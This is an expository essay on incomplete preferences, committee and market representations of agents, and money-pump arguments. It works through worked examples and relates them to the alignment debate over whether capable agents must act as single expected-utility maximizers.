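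*p* ≿ *q* if and only if E*ₚ*[*u*] ≥ E*_q*[*u*] for every *u* in *U*

Here E*ₚ*[*u*] is the expected value of *u* under the chances in *p*. Continuity means that if each lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as preferred as its counterpart in another, then the first sequence's limit is at least as preferred as the second's. If the preferences are also complete, one utility function is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

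Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, explains results of this kind geometrically. Moving from *q* to *p* shifts some probability from certain outcomes to others. By independence, only this shift matters, not the probabilities the two lotteries share. If the agent would accept each of two shifts, it would also accept them combined in any proportions. The acceptable shifts therefore form a convex cone, a region that spreads out from a point without any dents. Flat cuts through the tip can carve out any such cone that includes its boundary. Each cut corresponds to a utility function, with the shifts that raise its expected value on one side and the shifts that lower it on the other. A shift is inside the cone when it is on the right side of every cut, so no member of the committee vetoes it.

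Adding gambles can also reveal more about the committee's members. Candeal gives an example with four options where two quite different committees can produce the same preferences. If the options are foods, the agent prefers a pizza with both pepperoni and mushroom to a pizza with only one of them, but has no preference between the two single-topping pizzas, or between a salad and any of the pizzas.

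| | Committee 1: salad lover | Committee 1: salad hater | Committee 2: salad lover | Committee 2: salad hater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Salad | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

As long as every outcome is certain, the two committees make the same choices, although the salad lover prefers pepperoni to mushroom in Committee 1 and mushroom to pepperoni in Committee 2. But if the numbers are also utilities for gambles, the committees respond differently when offered a 60% chance of mushroom and a 40% chance of salad in exchange for a pepperoni pizza. Both members of Committee 1 accept, because for each of them the gamble has an expected utility of 2.2 and the pepperoni pizza has a utility of 2. In Committee 2, the salad hater vetoes the trade, because for them the gamble has an expected utility of 1.6 and the pepperoni pizza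 has a utility of 3. Committee 1 accepts the gamble even though it would veto a certain swap to either mushroom or salad. Its salad lover could gain twice as much as they could lose, and its salad hater could gain or lose the same amount but is more likely to gain.

We can't tell how many members the committee has, even from its preferences over gambles. Adding a member whose utility is the average of Alice's and Bob's would never change the result of a vote. More generally, two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences when every function in each set is a positively weighted sum of functions in the other plus a constant, or a limit of such sums.

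Leonetti shows that when there are uncountably many outcomes, some preferences satisfy the theorem's axioms but cannot be represented by any set of utilities. Dubra and colleagues avoid such cases by requiring a stronger form of continuity. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, whereas Wentworth wanted a committee whose members have their own beliefs. Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for agents with subjective beliefs and obtains a set of functions, at least one of which must combine a single probability distribution with a single utility function. The others may value the same outcome differently in different states of the world, so Nau needs a stronger axiom to make every member an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Neither theorem derives its axioms from the absence of losses, so Wentworth's conjecture that *inexploitable* systems can be described in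 this way goes further than both.

### The voting rule matters more than the members

A reader of Wentworth's essay argued that the requirement of unanimity was doing all the work, and Wentworth agreed that it was doing most of it. A different voting rule shows why. Suppose three people rank three pizzas as follows, from best to worst:

- pepperoni, mushroom, olive
- mushroom, olive, pepperoni
- olive, pepperoni, mushroom

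By majority vote, the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom, mushroom to olive, and olive to pepperoni. Someone could repeatedly charge it to swap around this cycle, as with the taxi traveler, even though each member has a utility function. If each member has a veto, the committee accepts no swaps.

A theorem in Leonetti's paper covers both unanimity and majority rule. If preferences over lotteries satisfy independence but need not be transitive or continuous, we can still describe them using groups of utility functions. The agent finds *p* at least as preferred as *q* when every group contains at least one function that gives *p* at least as high an expected utility as *q*. If each group has one member, this is unanimity. If the groups are the three possible pairs from a committee of three, it is majority rule, because every pair contains a supporter exactly when two or more members are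 in favor. So we learn very little from the fact that a system consists of maximizers until we know how they reach decisions. A market works like a unanimous committee without holding votes, because traders can refuse any exchange of their own goods and, in Wentworth's model, don't care what the others own.

### Does the committee exist?

A committee can describe a system's choices even if the system has no members. In the salad example, two different committees fit the same pattern of choice. Roberts treats the scales as possible attributes or contingencies. Leonetti mentions a car buyer who weighs price, fuel efficiency, safety and style, and a person unsure about their own future tastes. The mathematics is the same in all these cases, but the differences matter for the later claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that members would sign contracts to fill the preference gaps. Attributes such as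 price and safety can't sign contracts, although the buyer might still commit to a way of trading them off.

Wentworth suggested in the essay that the theorem supports theories of the human mind as a set of negotiating subagents. One reader objected that such theories claim more than that people have incomplete, acyclic preferences. Wentworth replied with the conjecture that committee-like behavior will rarely evolve without real subagents. If evolution alters the members of a committee that requires unanimity, the new committee still has acyclic preferences, so it won't waste resources by cycling through the same states. If a system only behaves like a committee, most small changes to its design would introduce cycles. Selection should therefore improve designs more easily when they contain real subagents.

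He offered no test of this, and later wrote that researchers would need to look for subagents in systems such as bacteria and trained neural networks. A design with only one utility function has the same protection, since changing that function never creates a cycle either. So the argument at most favors designs built from utility maximizers, and does not explain why a design would have several. It also assumes that evolution does not change the veto rule, but a mutation that replaced it with majority voting could bring the cycles back.

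## What economic theory proves about markets as single maximizers

Long before Wentworth's essay, economists asked whether a whole community can have preferences over its total holdings. They started from indifference curves, each of which joins all the bundles of goods that a person likes equally. Two different curves never cross. If they did, the person would like the bundle at the crossing as much as every bundle on either curve, so the two would be the same curve. A market with a utility function over its total holdings would also have indifference curves that never cross.

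### Community indifference curves

In papers from 1941 and 1942, Tibor Scitovsky defined the closest equivalent for a group. Take any allocation and ask which totals would be enough to keep everyone as well off as they are now, if someone divided the goods in the best possible way. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Money metric utilitarianism*, write this set as

S(*x*) = { Σ *yᵢ* : each trader *i* likes *yᵢ* at least as much as *xᵢ* }

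where *xᵢ* is what trader *i* owns now. The lower edge of the set is the community indifference curve. For a market whose members have vetoes, the curve separates the offers it accepts from the offers it refuses, because an offer that takes the totals below the curve must leave somebody worse off.

We can calculate the curves for Alice and Bob. D1 and D2 both total 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, so both curves pass through that point and cross there.

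| | Curve through D1 | Curve through D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Peppers needed with 80 mushrooms | 120.0 | 133.2 |
| Peppers needed with 100 mushrooms | 100 | 100 |
| Mushrooms needed with 80 peppers | 133.2 | 120.0 |

An outsider who wants 20 mushrooms has to pay about 20 peppers in D1 and about 33 in D2, where Bob is richer.

Scitovsky also found a paradox in a popular test of economic policy, which HET Website's *Tibor de Scitovsky, 1910-2002* calls the "Scitovsky Reversal Paradox". A change passes the test, due to Nicholas Kaldor, if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Suppose the market in D1 could move to an allocation with 121 peppers and 80 mushrooms, in which Alice has 60.5 peppers and 16 mushrooms and Bob has the rest. The move passes because, with 80 mushrooms, 120.0 peppers would be enough to keep both traders as well off as in D1. But the move back also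 passes, because with 100 mushrooms, about 92 peppers would be enough to keep both as well off as in the new allocation, and D1 has 100 peppers.

A market that followed Kaldor's test could therefore be used as a money pump. An outsider could repeatedly move it away from D1 and back, keeping one of Alice's peppers as a fee each time. Under the veto rule, Alice would block the first step because it would lower her utility from 12.68 to 10.98. The curves cross in both cases, so crossing curves alone don't make a market exploitable.

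### Gorman's condition

When do community indifference curves not cross? W. M. Gorman answered this in 1953 by asking when a market's total demand depends only on its total wealth. Let *Dᵢ*(*q*, *yᵢ*) be the bundle that trader *i* buys at prices *q* with wealth *yᵢ*. In the notation of Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, the requirement is that some function *D* satisfies

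*D*(*q*, Σ *yᵢ*) = Σ *Dᵢ*(*q*, *yᵢ*)

for every way of distributing the wealth. Now take one unit of wealth from Alice and give it to Bob. Total wealth is the same, so total demand must be the same, and Bob must buy exactly what Alice stops buying. Since this has to hold however rich each of them is, everyone's demand must have the form

*Dᵢ*(*q*, *y*) = *αᵢ*(*q*) + *β*(*q*) × *y*

The *αᵢ* may differ from person to person, but *β*, the extra goods a person buys with one more unit of wealth, must be the same for everyone at every level of wealth.

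Alice and Bob fail this condition. At any prices, Alice spends two-thirds of her wealth on peppers and Bob spends one-third of his. If wealth worth three peppers moves from Alice to Bob, she buys two fewer peppers and he buys only one more.

People with identical homothetic tastes fit Gorman's formula. Tastes are homothetic if someone who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything. People also fit the formula if they all own enough of a good, such as money, each unit of which is worth the same to them however much they have. They then put all extra wealth into that good, and payments in it can turn any gain in total value into a gain for everyone. Jackson and Yariv describe these two cases as essentially the only ones, but the formula also allows people to differ in their minimum needs. If one trader must have five peppers and another must have ten, but both divide the rest of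 their wealth in the same way, only their *αᵢ* differ.

The finding that such conditions are very strict predates Gorman. According to *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021), the result that no single consumer can represent a market at all prices and budgets goes back to a theorem Antonelli proved in 1886. Chambers and Hayashi conclude that Scitovsky's curves "typically cross" unless Gorman's conditions hold.

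### Almost any pattern of demand is possible

If a market need not act like a single maximizer, what can we say about its behavior? Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that the answer is very little. Their theorem concerns excess demand, which is what traders would want to own at given prices minus what they own already. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, lists the three properties of an individual's excess demand that survive when we add people together:

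- It is continuous, so small changes in price cause small changes in demand.
- Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

In Debreu's version of the theorem, these three properties are the only restrictions on total excess demand. For any function with the three properties and any minimum price above zero, there is a group of traders whose total excess demand equals that function whenever all prices are above the minimum. These traders have textbook preferences, meaning that they always want more and prefer mixtures to extremes. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (2024) notes that economists often call the result "anything goes".

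A simple example shows how odd a market's demand can be. Dan owns 100 mushrooms and wants two mushrooms with every pepper. Eve owns 100 peppers and wants two peppers with every mushroom. Neither has any use for goods beyond these ratios. An outsider posts a price and lets them trade as much as they like.

| Price of a mushroom | Dan buys (peppers, mushrooms) | Eve buys (peppers, mushrooms) | Total |
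|---|---|---|---|
| 2 peppers | 40, 80 | 50, 25 | 90, 105 |
| ½ pepper | 25, 50 | 80, 40 | 105, 90 |

At the high price their goods are worth 300 peppers, and they could have afforded the second total for 285. At the low price their goods are worth 150 peppers, and they could have afforded the first total for 142.5. So at each price they turn down the total they choose at the other, even though it costs less than their goods are worth. No single utility maximizer who likes both goods would do this. They even want more mushrooms when mushrooms cost four times as much, because the high price makes Dan, who likes mushrooms, rich.

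The outsider can make either trade with Dan and Eve from their initial holdings, but he cannot make both. At the high price he gives the market 5 mushrooms for 10 peppers, and at the low price he gives it 5 peppers for 10 mushrooms. Doing both would gain him 5 of each good for nothing, but after the first trade Dan and Eve each own peppers and mushrooms in exactly the ratio they want, and they will not trade again at any price.

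The traders in the theorem meet the conditions of the earlier proof, so once they have reached an efficient allocation, no outsider can exploit them, however strange their total demand. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how a market's demand responds to prices from the fact that the market cannot be exploited.

The theorem shows that for each pattern of demand, some group of traders would produce it, but it does not show that real markets produce strange patterns. It also leaves out prices close to zero. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) shows that the theorem does not extend in the obvious way to all positive prices. Kirman reports a similar objection from Yves Balasko but thinks it makes little difference.

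Making consumers more alike does not always prevent the theorem from applying. Mantel showed in 1976 that it holds even if everyone's preferences are homothetic, as long as they differ. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch found that it holds even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. Those shared preferences can't be homothetic, because identical homothetic preferences would satisfy Gorman's condition. *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices* (2026) uses homothetic preferences that deliberately differ across consumers to build an economy with no single representative consumer.

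A market of maximizers need not behave like a single maximizer, but making people less alike sometimes does help. Kirman describes an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which preferences are so spread out that total demand becomes regular. In the limit, it matches the demand of one consumer with logarithmic utility like Carol's, even though the individuals don't have to maximize anything, only stay within their budgets.

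### When a market does act as one maximizer

A market can have a utility function over its totals if something fixes the distribution of wealth. In 1961 Edmund Eisenberg proved this for people with homothetic tastes who receive fixed shares of total income, even if their tastes differ. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) says that most recent work outside research on algorithms and fair division has overlooked the result.

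For Alice and Bob the function is easy to find. If Alice always has a share *s* of the wealth and Bob has the rest, a market with *P* peppers and *M* mushrooms maximizes

(1 + *s*) ln *P* + (2 − *s*) ln *M*

With equal shares, this function is 1.5(ln *P* + ln *M*), so the market has exactly Carol's preferences. In D1 Alice owns two-thirds of the wealth, and the function has the same preferences as 5 ln *P* + 4 ln *M*. In D2 she owns one-third, and it has the same preferences as 4 ln *P* + 5 ln *M*. So the market has a different utility function for every distribution of wealth, and any windfall or trade that changes the distribution also changes the function.

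A result that Takashi Negishi used in 1960 applies to more kinds of taste. If utilities are concave, meaning that each extra unit of a good is worth no more than the one before, every efficient allocation maximizes some weighted sum of the traders' utilities. For Alice and Bob, the weights are their shares of the wealth. D1 maximizes the sum that gives Alice's utility twice the weight of Bob's, and D2 maximizes the sum with those weights swapped.

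However, this doesn't make a market with vetoes maximize that sum. Suppose an outsider offers peppers for 20 mushrooms from the market in D1. A maximizer of 5 ln *P* + 4 ln *M* would require at least about 19.5 peppers, while Alice and Bob would require slightly more than 20. At a price between these, the trade would raise the weighted sum but leave at least one trader worse off. The two rules nearly agree when offers are small, but differ more as offers get larger.

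Economists who study asset prices extend the weighted sum across time and uncertainty. In a complete market, people can trade claims on every good at every date and in every possible event, such as a claim to a mushroom next year if it rains. If they all trade before anything happens, the resulting allocation is efficient, so one set of weights covers all the dates and events. *Intertemporal Asset Pricing with Heterogeneous Consumers and without Demand Aggregation* (Constantinides, 1982) uses this approach to price assets as if one investor owned everything. The alternative title of *Why Not Subagents?*, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences", suggests the same connection.

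### Sharing a windfall before and after it arrives

Alice and Bob's windfall shows what complete markets add. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the 40 peppers and 40 mushrooms arrive in the way that leads to D1 or the way that leads to D2. If they make no agreement, Alice's expected utility is

½ × 12.68 + ½ × 10.82 = 11.75

and so is Bob's. They could instead agree before the toss to pool everything, with Alice taking 66.7 peppers and 33.3 mushrooms and Bob taking 33.3 peppers and 66.7 mushrooms. Each of them would then be certain of a utility of 11.91. To either trader, this is worth as much as having about 5% more of both goods whichever way the coin lands.

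Both traders therefore agree before the coin toss to pool. But if the toss produces D1, Alice has a utility of 12.68, and sharing would reduce it to 11.91. Unless something binds her to the agreement, she refuses, and in D2 Bob would refuse for the same reason. The pool needs a contract that both sign before the toss and that someone can enforce afterwards.

With the contract, the pair's wealth shares no longer depend on the coin. If the contract also fixes equal shares for other windfalls, their market ranks totals by ln *P* + ln *M*. The equal shares come from the fair coin and the symmetry of the example. If the coin favored D1 by three to one and the traders bought and sold claims at competitive prices, Alice would end up with 7/12 of the wealth and the market would maximize 19 ln *P* + 17 ln *M*. The contract determines the market's utility function, and the contract's terms depend on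 the traders' luck and bargaining positions.

It also settles only the events it covers. If an unforeseen windfall arrives, the person who receives it can keep it, and the shares change again. Leisen (2020) points out a related problem in asset pricing, where an imagined investor used to explain prices over one period may need a different form of utility function over another.

### Redistribution without consent

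Another way to determine the distribution of income is to give someone the power to change it. In *Social Indifference Curves*, Samuelson (1956) considered a society that redistributes income after every change in its total quantities of goods, so as to maximize some measure of social welfare. The totals then determine the allocation, so society can rank them by how much welfare they allow. Samuelson illustrates this with a family, whose members may share what they have by a common standard no matter who earned it.

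Gorman (1959), in *Are Social Indifference Curves Convex?*, later doubted that such a society's curves must have the usual bowed shape. *Empirical Welfare Economics* nevertheless confirms the main idea for a case where economists observe only what people buy. If an efficient rule determines incomes, a representative consumer exists quite generally.

The rule has to override vetoes. An authority that gave Alice and Bob equal weight would respond to D1 by taking 13.3 peppers and 16.7 mushrooms from Alice and giving them to Bob. Alice would never agree to this, so trade alone would not bring it about. HET Website's *The Paretian System* reports that Knut Wicksell similarly argued against Vilfredo Pareto that free competition leads to one of infinitely many efficient allocations, and that this one need not be the best for society.

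### Representatives who misrepresent

Jackson and Yariv ask for something different from a representative agent. They want the utility that it gets from the average bundle to equal the average of people's own utilities, using the same general form of utility function for everyone:

Σ *λᵢ* V(*xᵢ*; *aᵢ*) = V(Σ *λᵢ xᵢ*; *ā*)

Here *λᵢ* is person *i*'s weight, *aᵢ* describes that person's tastes, and *ā* describes the representative's. The equation must hold for every allocation. They prove that this requires utility to be linear in goods, so that a tenth pepper is worth as much as the first, and almost no economic model uses such a function.

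For example, with equal weights, Alice and Bob's average utility is 11.75 in D1 and 11.91 when they pool, although the totals are the same. No function of the totals can equal both numbers. But if their shares are fixed and equal, their market maximizes ln *P* + ln *M*, so a market can fail Jackson and Yariv's test and still choose exactly as a single maximizer would. The theorem covers inefficient allocations as well as efficient ones, so it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests.

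The second theorem concerns things that a group shares, such as a public park. Its condition is weaker but still excludes most standard models. Suppose two people with equal weight share a reward and each has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that their caution about gambling a given fraction of the reward doesn't depend on its size. One has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.2 and the other 0.8. The coefficient for their average utility is 0.5 when the reward is 1 and about 0.24 when it is 100. The pair could still consistently follow this average as a utility function, but it doesn't have the constant relative risk aversion that each of them has.

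Even a representative that predicts every choice may be a poor guide to what people want. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison with two people whose shares of total income are fixed. Their total purchases match those of a single imagined maximizer, but the maximizer prefers the first of two situations while both people prefer the second.

The representative's choices can match the pair's combined choices even if it prefers situation *a* while both people prefer what they get in situation *b*. At the prices in *a*, each person's bundle from *b* must have been too expensive, or they would have bought it. The total from *b* was therefore too expensive for the pair as well, so their purchases in *a* don't show that they rejected it. The representative's preference for *a* comes from choices at other prices, which connect the two situations indirectly. Eisenberg's representative always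 prefers *b* in such cases, because its utility is a weighted sum of the real people's utilities and rises whenever all of theirs do.

Kirman also criticizes what he calls a "trick" in macroeconomics. Economists take an efficient equilibrium and invent a consumer whose indifference curve just touches the price line there. This consumer's choice matches the market outcome in that equilibrium, but there is no reason to expect the two to match after a change in policy. For Alice and Bob, the trick would be to observe D1, conclude that the market maximizes 5 ln *P* + 4 ln *M*, and use that function to predict the outcome in D2.

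### Exchange without an auctioneer

Most of these theorems assume that all trade happens at final equilibrium prices. In the usual story, an auctioneer calls out prices and adjusts them until supply equals demand, and nobody trades before then. The economist Duncan Foley points out that people in real markets have to discover prices by trading, so many of their trades happen at other prices. Any series of mutually beneficial trades still leads toward an efficient allocation, but which one depends on the trades along the way, so people who start with the same tastes and goods can finish with different amounts.

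In this example, unlike the windfall one, the difference arises inside the market. Suppose Alice starts with 10 peppers and 90 mushrooms, and Bob with 90 peppers and 10 mushrooms, which gives each a utility of 9.10. If Alice drives a hard bargain and gets 70 peppers for 40 mushrooms, they arrive at D1. If Bob does, and Alice gets only 40 peppers for 70 mushrooms, they arrive at D2. Both traders gain a great deal in either case. An auctioneer would instead have set a price of 1, and they would have reached the pooled allocation.

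This example meets Soares's request for one that doesn't depend on different starting distributions, but its starting allocation is very inefficient. A middleman who arrived before Alice and Bob had traded could have left with about 60 of each good.

Deride, Jofré and Rockafellar (2023), in *Reaching an Equilibrium of Prices and Holdings of Goods*, prove that people who trade in pairs, one good at a time for money, reach an efficient equilibrium if everyone always wants to keep some of every good. In one simulation, they gave five traders money and nine other goods, and ran the market 50 times from the same starting holdings, with the traders meeting in random order. Every run reached an equilibrium, but prices and holdings differed between runs. Even among the four runs that differed most, no price varied by more than about 4%.

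Results can be much further from the auctioneer's. In a simulation with three traders and very uneven starting holdings, one good's price was about 0.05 in two runs, while the auctioneer's price would have been 0.49. One trader finished with more than 70 units of that good instead of fewer than 7. The two runs had similar results, so how people trade seems to have mattered more here than whom they met first.

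### What "representative agent" means

Economists use "representative" in several senses, and a market can have a representative in one sense but not in another. *Beyond the Mean* (2024) calls a representative "positive" if it accounts for total demand and "normative" if it also reflects people's welfare. The theorems above require further distinctions.

| What the representative must match | Does the market of Alice and Bob have one? |
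|---|---|
| Total demand for every distribution of wealth (Gorman) | No, because their tastes differ |
| Total demand when a rule fixes the distribution (Eisenberg, Samuelson) | Yes, but a different rule gives a different one |
| Prices at one equilibrium (Constantinides) | Yes, but D1 and D2 need different ones |
| Average utility at every allocation (Jackson and Yariv) | No, because their utilities are not linear |

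The coherence argument requires a single utility function that predicts which offers the market will accept, whatever its history. None of the positive results provides such a function for traders who can only swap goods, because something other than those swaps has to keep the distribution of wealth fixed.

Some alignment researchers who searched this literature after Wentworth's essay found no result general enough to be useful to them. They concluded that a representative agent in economics is supposed to resemble typical individuals, and that the term doesn't cover the question of whether a market has complete preferences. This fairly describes Jackson and Yariv's theorem, which restricts the form of the representative's utility function, but not Gorman's, which assumes only that total demand depends on total wealth and derives the form of people's tastes from that.

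It also overlooks the older work on community preferences, which rarely uses the term "representative agent". Scitovsky's crossing curves show that a group's acceptable trades need not fit any ranking of its totals, and a section of Samuelson's paper is titled "Proof of the nonexistence of community indifference contours". The researchers were right that economists mostly had other purposes, such as judging policies or simplifying models. Neither Scitovsky's curves nor Gorman's condition shows whether a group without a single ranking must eventually pass up something that all its members want.

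## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be led into a loss?

A market whose members have vetoes has preferential gaps, so according to the coherence argument it is liable to follow dominated strategies. We can test this first on a single agent, because it has no members who might disagree about the result. Suppose the woman with a preferential gap between her parents' piano and their photograph albums would still have that gap if either came with a few extra dollars.

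### Two ways to trade across a gap

She owns the piano and knows every offer that is coming. The first is to swap the piano for the albums. If she accepts, she can then swap the albums and a dollar for the piano. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she ends up with the piano and a dollar less than if she had refused the first. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a case like this in 1997. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump, where a "souring" of an option is the same option made slightly worse.

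A sweetening pump starts with the same offer, but the second offer pays her a dollar to take the piano back. Refusing the first swap is now the mistake, because it leaves her with only the piano when she could have had the piano and a dollar. She has followed a dominated strategy even though nobody has taken anything from her.

| | Souring pump | Sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses the first swap | piano | piano |
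| She makes only the first swap | albums | albums |
| She makes both swaps | piano, less $1 | piano, plus $1 |
| Which result is a mistake? | piano, less $1 | piano |

Suppose she follows the rule "keep what you have" and swaps only for something she prefers. Wentworth's 2019 essay uses this rule, and a market with vetoes applies it to allocations. In both pumps she refuses the first swap and keeps the piano, so she avoids a loss in the souring pump but misses a gain in the sweetening pump. The rule makes her inexploitable, but it does not make her an agent that takes sure gains, meaning one that never refuses a set of offers that together would certainly leave it better off. If she instead accepted every swap across a gap, she would gain a dollar in the sweetening pump and lose one in the souring pump.

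### A pump that forces the loss

Both pumps are non-forcing, meaning that the agent could drop out at some step without acting irrationally. In a forcing pump, the agent's preferences require it to go along at every step. Gustafsson admits that non-forcing pumps make poor exploitation schemes. The woman may well stop at the albums, and then the exploiter has merely traded the albums for a piano.

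He therefore builds a forcing pump out of four offers. The woman again starts with the piano:

1. She can pay $1 to keep the piano and end the offers.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2 to do the same.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap the piano for the albums, which also ends the offers.
4. If she refuses that too, she can swap the piano for the albums less $1.

Refusing all four offers leaves her with the piano for free. But suppose she reasons backwards from the last offer. There she has a gap between the piano and the albums less $1, so she might choose either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the albums less $1, and could not get her anything she prefers to the albums, so she should accept it. The second offer is then a choice between the piano less $2 and the albums, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with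 the piano less $2, and could not get her anything she prefers to the piano less $1, so she accepts it and pays $1.

The argument relies on a principle of precaution, which says that an agent shouldn't enter a situation that might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with something better. *Money-Pump Arguments* derives this principle from the souring pump. If the woman makes both swaps there, at least one must be a mistake. The second can't be, because by then the piano without a fee is no longer available, so the first must be. Since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she will in fact do later, the first swap is a mistake even if she would have stopped at the albums.

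The conclusion is still odd, because a woman who refused four times would keep her piano without ever acting against a preference. She pays only because she treats her own later choices as a risk she can't control.

### What the theorems assume

Gustafsson's pump rests on premises about rationality that a critic can reject. A theorem linking gaps to losses would be harder to escape, and writers on AI have often claimed that such theorems exist. Thornley went through the usual candidates in 2023 and found that none of them does the job:

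- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has completeness among its axioms and does not concern losses.
- Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given. It also assumes completeness and also leaves losses out.
- Dutch book theorems do concern losses. If an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, some set of bets that it would accept guarantees a loss. But these theorems restrict beliefs, and an agent with perfectly good beliefs can have gaps in its preferences.
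- The complete class theorem comes closest. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. No other policy dominates a given policy exactly when that policy maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every state of the world a positive chance. But the theorem starts from an agent with complete and transitive preferences about what happens in each state.

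Omohundro's 2007 attempt to derive expected utility from an absence of vulnerabilities has the same gap. It moves from preferences without cycles to a full ranking, which is valid only if the preferences are complete. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) also assume complete preferences, though his argument against cycles does not.

Thornley is right that the theorems don't prove that gaps in an agent's preferences cause losses. But that doesn't show that an agent with gaps can avoid losses. The rule "keep what you have" has already failed, so the agent needs a better one.

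### Remembering what one turned down

Under Thornley's rule, an agent that has turned down an option will not later choose anything it likes less than that option. In the souring pump, the woman may swap the piano for the albums, but she will not then pay a dollar to get the piano back, because she has already turned down keeping it for free.

Could the rule ever make the agent act against her preferences? Suppose her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows in advance that she can either stop with A or go on to choose between B and C.

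1. She goes on only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A.
2. Suppose B is worse than A. The rule then forbids B and leaves her with C.
3. This would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B.
4. But then C would also be worse than A. Both options would be worse than A, and she would have stopped at the start.

The same reasoning extends to longer sequences. But the rule doesn't by itself deal with the sweetening pump, because when she refuses the first swap there, she has not yet turned anything down. Replying to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposed a broader version, the Caprice Rule, which compares whole sequences of trades. An agent rules out any sequence if another available one ends in something that all the agent's utility functions rank at least as high and at least one ranks higher. It then picks arbitrarily from what is left. In the sweetening pump, she rules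 out keeping the piano because she could have the piano and a dollar. She makes the first swap, and then she may keep the albums or take the piano and the dollar.

Gustafsson objects that rules of this kind violate decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still open. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* reads this principle as assuming that agents cannot remember. In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson says that memory is not the issue. The woman at the second offer may remember the free piano, but she can no longer have it, so it gives her no reason to reject a piano that costs a dollar. He also points out that completing her preferences would protect her from the pumps too, so a wish to avoid them can't by itself justify the rule.

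Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, answers that this debate about rationality hardly matters for artificial agents. If an agent can make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice, money pumps give it no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. This seems the right answer to the coherence argument, which predicts how capable machines will behave. A machine that never loses money is under no pressure to change, even if its reasons can be faulted. But Gustafsson's last point limits this answer too, because if two designs are equally safe from losses, the threat of losses doesn't tell us which one training will produce.

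### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turns the idea of remembering earlier options into a precise rule and proves what it achieves. The rule is called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point the agent considers the plans still open to it and does two things:

1. It discards every plan that it likes less than some other, and then any plan that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one.
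2. From the plans that remain, it picks any that was not strictly worse than an alternative at an earlier point.

The second step only breaks ties, so it never makes the agent choose something it likes less than another available option. At the second offer in the souring pump, both the albums and the piano less $1 pass the first step. Only the albums pass the second step, because the agent could have kept the piano earlier without paying $1.

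The proofs need only a condition weaker than transitivity. If each option in a chain is at least as preferred as the next, and at least one is strictly preferred to the next, the chain cannot lead back to its start. Some complete and transitive ranking is compatible with the agent's preferences if and only if this condition holds.

How well the agent does depends on how it looks ahead, and Petersen takes the main possibilities in turn.

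| How the agent looks ahead | What the propositions establish |
|---|---|
| It doesn't | With no uncertainty, no forcing pump works, even without the second step |
| It picks the best plan without asking whether it will keep to it | It never ends with a dominated result; with uncertainty, this holds if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| It reasons backwards from its later choices | It never ends with a dominated result, with or without uncertainty |
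| It fixes a plan and keeps to it | The same, by construction |

The first row is consistent with Gustafsson's four-offer pump, which works only on an agent that takes precautions against its own later choices. Foresight without memory is not enough, since Petersen also proves that an agent that reasons backwards but skips the second step can still end up with a dominated result.

All this assumes that the agent knows which offers might come. If the woman doesn't know that the sweetening pump includes a second offer, she may keep the piano and regret it. Someone with complete preferences who is exactly indifferent between the piano and the albums may do the same, so the problem is missing information rather than incomplete preferences.

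### Does the rule fill the gaps after all?

Surprise offers raise a different problem. Suppose the woman chooses the albums over the piano with $500, and a stranger then offers her the piano with $499 in exchange for the albums. She originally had no preference between these two, but the rule makes her refuse because she has already turned down the piano with $500. An onlooker would conclude that she likes the albums more. Each surprise can restrict her choices further, and after enough of them she might behave like someone with no gaps in her preferences.

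Petersen calls this effect trammelling, and proves limits on it for cases without chance events. If the surprises only add new routes to options the agent already knew about, trammelling never happens. If they add new options, it can happen, but it doesn't affect every choice. The options can be sorted into classes so that the agent can compare two options exactly when they are in the same class. An earlier refusal can rule out an option only if the refused option was better, and therefore in the same class. It can never rule out the best option in a class, so the agent can still choose among the best options of the different classes, however many surprises it meets.

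This limit requires options to sort into classes, and the woman's don't. She can surely compare the piano plus a million dollars with either the piano or the albums, but she can't compare the piano with the albums. One of the other propositions still applies to her, because it requires only transitive preferences. She remains free to choose among options she can't compare with one another, as long as she likes none of them less than some other option she has come across.

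Critics make the more basic objection that remembering one's refusals is itself a way of completing one's preferences. However the agent represents its options internally, an outsider sees it treat its first choice as at least as good as what it refused, and continue to do so. Petersen replies that we should ask which plans were acceptable at the start. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay, because it might head for the water if offered the same choice tomorrow.

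Wentworth was not satisfied with the rule. As he understood it, the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the outset and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Completion still happens, but all at the start, and anyone worried about what a machine will do cares about the plan it actually follows.

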